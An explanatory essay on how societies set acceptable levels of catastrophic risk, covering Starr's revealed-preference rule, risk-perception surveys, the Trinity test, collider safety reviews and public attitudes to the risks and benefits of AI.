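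*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes Chauncey Starr's three main conclusions. The risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit. They accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. They also seem to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease, which averages about one in a million per hour.

If the cube rule were right, doubling the benefit would multiply the accepted risk by eight, whereas under the rule for p*, doubling a small gain only doubles the acceptable risk. Someone who followed the cube rule would get a quarter as much benefit per unit of risk after the benefit doubled. Diminishing marginal utility can't explain this, because it makes people less willing to take extra risks as the gains grow.

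### Fitting the curves again

Otway and Cohen went back to Starr's own data and found that the cube rule did not hold up.

| Data | Power of benefit that fits best | Effect of doubling the benefit on accepted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's rule | 3 | 8 times |
| Miners' extra pay for danger | 1 | 2 times |
| Voluntary activities | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities | About 6 | About 64 times |

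The result for miners changed because Starr had counted the whole wage as payment for risk, although miners would be paid for their work even in a perfectly safe mine. Suppose one mine pays $2.50 an hour, and another pays $3.00 and has twice as many accidents. Risk then seems to rise with almost the fourth power of the wage. But if $2.00 of each wage pays for the work itself, the payment for risk also doubles, from $0.50 to $1.00. Otway and Cohen subtracted this $2.00 and got a nearly straight line, as the rule for p* would predict.

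Even that line may not mean much. Large coal mines generally paid more than small ones despite having fewer accidents, so wages depended on other things too. Two other researchers added data from more states and other kinds of mining and concluded that the figures didn't support any general relationship.

The curve for involuntary risks is based on only three points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power. Starr had included natural hazards as a fourth, but placed them arbitrarily because they have no benefit. The refitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risks cross, so the ratio between them is not a constant 1,000.

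The ratio also depends on how one values electricity. Starr put its benefit at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen point out that valuing it by the industry's output gives about $100. Under a cube rule, a tenfold change in benefit corresponds to a thousandfold change in risk, so using the lower figure would move electricity from Starr's involuntary curve to his voluntary one.

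Starr attached warnings to his results, and Otway and Cohen worried mainly about people who repeated his numbers without those warnings. They accept that people weigh benefits against risks in some way, but doubt that any simple formula describes how. Starr's cube rule is not a sound basis for setting a threshold.

### Tolerating a risk and accepting it

The main problem with Starr's method, which a better curve would not have solved, is its assumption that society has already found an "essentially optimum" balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. People may put up with a risk because they don't know about it, have no alternative, or lack the power to change it. For example, a miner may take a dangerous job because the town has no other employer, even if he doesn't think the pay is worth the danger. Otway and Cohen add that people base their decisions on what they believe the risks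 to be, not on the actual risks found in accident records.

Even a free and well-informed choice shows only that a person's threshold is at least as high as the risk they took. Someone who flies when the chance of a fatal crash is one in ten million might also accept a risk a hundred times higher. Flying may be that safe because airlines could afford to make it safe, not because passengers would have refused a greater risk. Starr's method therefore gives only a lower limit on the risk people would accept when they choose freely, and not even a lower limit when the risk is imposed on them.

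### Asking people what is safe enough

In 1978, psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published a survey that asked people directly. The 76 participants, who were members of a civic group, the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their spouses, judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power.

One group scored each item's total benefit to society, ignoring its risks, and the other scored its risk of death, ignoring its benefits. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item twice as risky would get a 20. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. The researchers divided the risk score by this factor to find the acceptable level. A technology with a risk score of 50 that ought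 to be five times safer would have an acceptable level of 10.

About half of the judgements were that an item should be safer, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that society had already struck the right balance. There was little relationship between the benefit people saw in an item and its current risk. But the acceptable level of risk did tend to be higher for more beneficial items. The correlation was 0.42 when the people who had scored risks set the acceptable levels, and 0.31 when the people who had scored benefits did. (A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 none.)

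This supports the direction of Starr's claim but not its strength. Differences in benefit accounted for only 10 to 18 percent of the variation in acceptable risk. With 30 items, a correlation as large as 0.31 would occur by chance about one time in ten.

The survey results also differed from Starr's account of why people accept some risks more readily than others. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report that acceptance depends not only on whether people choose a risk, but also on whether they can control it, how familiar and well understood it is, whether it could kill many people at once, and whether those who bear it also get the benefits. Many of these features occur together, and most of the differences between hazards can be explained by how much dread a risk inspires and how poorly people understand it. The more dread a hazard inspired,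 the more people wanted its risk reduced and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

Experts asked to judge risk mostly seem to estimate deaths in an average year. Ordinary people can estimate those deaths reasonably well when asked, but when asked about "risk" they also consider possible disasters and threats to future generations. For a technology that could cause ruin, the public's broader idea of risk is better, because a measure based on yearly deaths would show zero risk from a danger that could kill everyone but has killed nobody so far.

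Some apparent overreactions to accidents also make sense. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no immediate deaths but did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people treat such an accident as a warning of future trouble. Regulators did much the same when they stopped natalizumab after three cases of brain infection.

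### A replication with strange answers

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey online with 75 Americans from a wider range of backgrounds. People ranked the 30 items by risk and by benefit in almost the same order as in 1978. They judged about two-thirds of the current risks acceptable, compared with 40 percent in the original survey. But the link between benefit and acceptable risk was no longer statistically significant, with the two correlations now at −0.12 and −0.19.

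Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of these activities have become safer since 1978, and that people now think scientists understand the risks well. Neither change explains some of their results. Participants who had scored risks apparently wanted skiing and police work to become about 12 times safer, but thought smoking and handguns were already about safe enough and that pesticides could be riskier. Participants who had scored benefits answered similarly, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The answers may have been matched to the wrong activities. Unless someone rules that out, the replication is weak evidence that benefits no longer matter to people.

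### Benefits can make a danger look smaller

The rule for p* treats the size of the gain and the probability of catastrophe as separate estimates, but people often don't judge them separately. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1983 study that sorted people by how they judged a set of hazards. Some saw trade-offs and rated certain activities as both risky and highly beneficial. Others were "polarized" and rated high-benefit activities as low in risk and low-benefit ones as high in risk.

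In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues published experiments that tested whether one judgement causes the other. They gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, although they had learned nothing new about it. The link between the two judgements was also stronger when people had to answer quickly. The researchers concluded that people base both judgements on a general feeling of liking or disliking, a shortcut they named the affect heuristic.

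This can distort a halting decision. Suppose a technology would cause a loss of 990 in a catastrophe and bring a gain of 10 otherwise, so the threshold for halting it is a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. An official who thinks the risk is 1.5 percent should halt it. If a new forecast doubles the gain, the threshold rises to about 2 percent, and the official can properly let the technology go ahead. But if the forecast also makes the official feel that the risk is only 0.5 percent, the technology will seem to have a wide margin of safety that no evidence supports. If better evidence then put the risk at 3 percent, the official might not take that evidence seriously enough.

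A correlation between high benefit and low risk isn't always a mistake, because some technologies really are both useful and safe. The practical remedy is to have different people estimate the gain and the danger, as Fischhoff and colleagues did in their survey. (This also means that their averages can't show how strongly the two judgements were linked in any one person's mind.)

### Three in a million

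Experts have occasionally had to decide how much risk of destroying the world was acceptable. The best-known example comes from the project that built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction among nuclei of nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the oceans. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory, took the concern to Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the project.

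In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an article based on an interview with Compton. By her account, he had decided to stop work on the atomic bomb if the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued, and the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test in July 1945.

There are good reasons to doubt this story. It appeared 14 years after the test, in a popular magazine, and no known wartime document contains the number. In his 1956 memoir, Compton described a stricter standard, that nobody should build the bombs without a firm conclusion that they could not ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, later said the calculations had shown that ignition was impossible, not just improbable.

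In the surviving technical report, from 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that the reactions would release with the energy that would escape. They found that the losses would exceed the energy released, even under assumptions that favoured ignition. Such a calculation gives a margin of safety, not a probability, and Buck or Compton may have converted the margin into a probability.

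Taken at face value, the threshold would have been strange. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, about as many as the Second World War killed every six hours on average. By the rule for p*, someone who counted only people then alive should have accepted that risk if the bomb would save more than 7,000 lives. But if extinction would also have prevented the lives of 1,000 future people for each person alive, the expected loss would have been about 7 million, and the bomb would have had to shorten the war by more than eight months to justify the risk.

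The benefit had also changed by the time of the test. The project began largely from fear that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany had surrendered in May 1945. If Compton had based his threshold on the benefit, he should have recalculated it then. Nothing in Buck's account suggests that he did, so the story is poor evidence that experts accept more risk when there is more to gain.

### Colliders and the end of the world

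Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. RHIC smashes the nuclei of heavy atoms together. Some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert any ordinary matter it touched into strange matter, until it had converted the whole Earth.

Brookhaven asked four physicists to review the danger, and three physicists at the European laboratory CERN wrote a separate assessment. Both groups drew on evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have caused similar collisions for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago, and stars should be exploding more often than astronomers observe. The CERN group calculated that RHIC had less than a 1 in 50 million chance of causing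 a catastrophe. The Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious limit from the cosmic-ray evidence was much weaker, about 1 in 100,000, but they also had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets could not form.

These were upper limits, not estimates of the risk. The physicist Adrian Kent argued in 2004 that they were still far too loose to be reassuring on their own. With 6 billion people alive, a risk of 1 in 50 million means up to 120 expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 means up to 60,000. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment expected to kill 120 bystanders. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with official policy on radiation hazards, the risk should be no higher than about one in a million billion per year, even if future generations are ignored.

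The basic rule supports part of Kent's criticism. Suppose the research was worth $1 billion and each life is worth $10 million, the figure Jones uses. If only living people count, the threshold is then about 1 in 60 million. The CERN group's limit is slightly above that, and the cautious Brookhaven limit is 600 times the threshold. Counting future generations would lower the threshold and leave both limits far too high.

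But Kent's limit is hard to defend if only living people count. At $10 million per life, it would forbid a year of research even if its benefits were worth more than about $60. The limit makes more sense if extinction would also prevent an enormous number of future lives. The right limit depends far more on whether future people count than on how valuable the physics is.

CERN reviewed the safety of its own Large Hadron Collider (LHC) again in 2008, shortly before it started. The reviewers calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth. Taken alone, Earth's survival shows with 95 percent confidence only that the risk per programme is below about 1 in 33,000, and it is weaker evidence because nobody would be here to observe a failure. Cosmic-ray collisions also differ from those in a collider because their products usually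 fly off at high speed, while a collider might make something slow enough for Earth's gravity to capture.

To answer these objections, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast-moving microscopic black hole. A black hole of the dangerous kind would then destroy the star, yet astronomers can see many of these stars that are very old. The 2008 reviewers concluded that the LHC posed no danger, so they did not need to ask how much risk its discoveries would justify.

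### A flaw in the argument

A calculation that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the LHC as their main example. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

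A safety report usually gives only the risk of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that risk is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possible flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the true risk is about 1,000 times the reported one. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic, given how often scientists have to correct or retract published work.

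The United States made such an error in 1954, when it tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected it to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, because they assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. That lithium added greatly to the explosion, which reached 15 million tons and spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

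The hardest quantity to estimate is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A mistake in a proof of safety doesn't make an experiment dangerous, and most experiments with no safety report are harmless. In the example above, if that chance were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the possibility of a flaw would only double the total risk, to two in a billion. Ord and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't show that the LHC was unsafe, but it does show that a single argument can rarely justify confidence in a probability as small as Kent's limit.

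If two safety arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million. So the reviewers of both colliders were wise to combine theory with evidence from space.

Such errors matter less when the estimated risk is already large. Adding one in a million to a 1 percent risk from AI barely changes the estimate, but someone claiming that a powerful AI system had only a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would need several strong, independent arguments.

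### What people would accept for AI's benefits

Everyone would share the risk of an AI catastrophe, but most polls measure only whether people are worried about AI, not how much risk they would accept for its benefits. Someone who is worried might still accept a 1 percent risk of catastrophe for a cure for cancer, while someone who isn't worried might accept no risk because they expect little benefit.

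Some surveys come closer to asking people to weigh risk against benefit. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, found that 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In another 2025 poll, by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Taken literally, "proven safe" means accepting almost no risk, however large the benefit. But neither question gave a probability of catastrophe or described what people would lose from a delay, so the results can't test Häggström's guess that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of extinction for a chance to live to 1,000.

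A better survey would randomly assign people to groups, tell each group about a benefit of a different size, and ask for the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept. Comparing the groups would show whether larger benefits raise people's thresholds and by how much. The survey should also state what happens if people refuse the risk, since many may assume that safer AI would arrive a little later. Answers about tiny probabilities would still be unreliable, because few people intuitively understand the difference between one in a million and one in a billion.

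The answers might also depend on how the survey describes the future. In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked British participants to compare the step from no catastrophe to one that kills 80 percent of people with the step from that catastrophe to extinction. Only about a quarter thought the second step was worse. When the researchers asked other participants to imagine that humanity would have a very long and much better future if it avoided extinction, about three-quarters thought so. A survey that described great benefits from AI could therefore make people more willing to take a risk for them, or more aware of what extinction would destroy.

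*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one AI developer's safety framework a score of 0 percent for how the company decided what level of risk was acceptable. The assessment found no evidence that the company had consulted the public or sought regulators' guidance on the question, or that it had justified any departure from the risk limits used in other industries.
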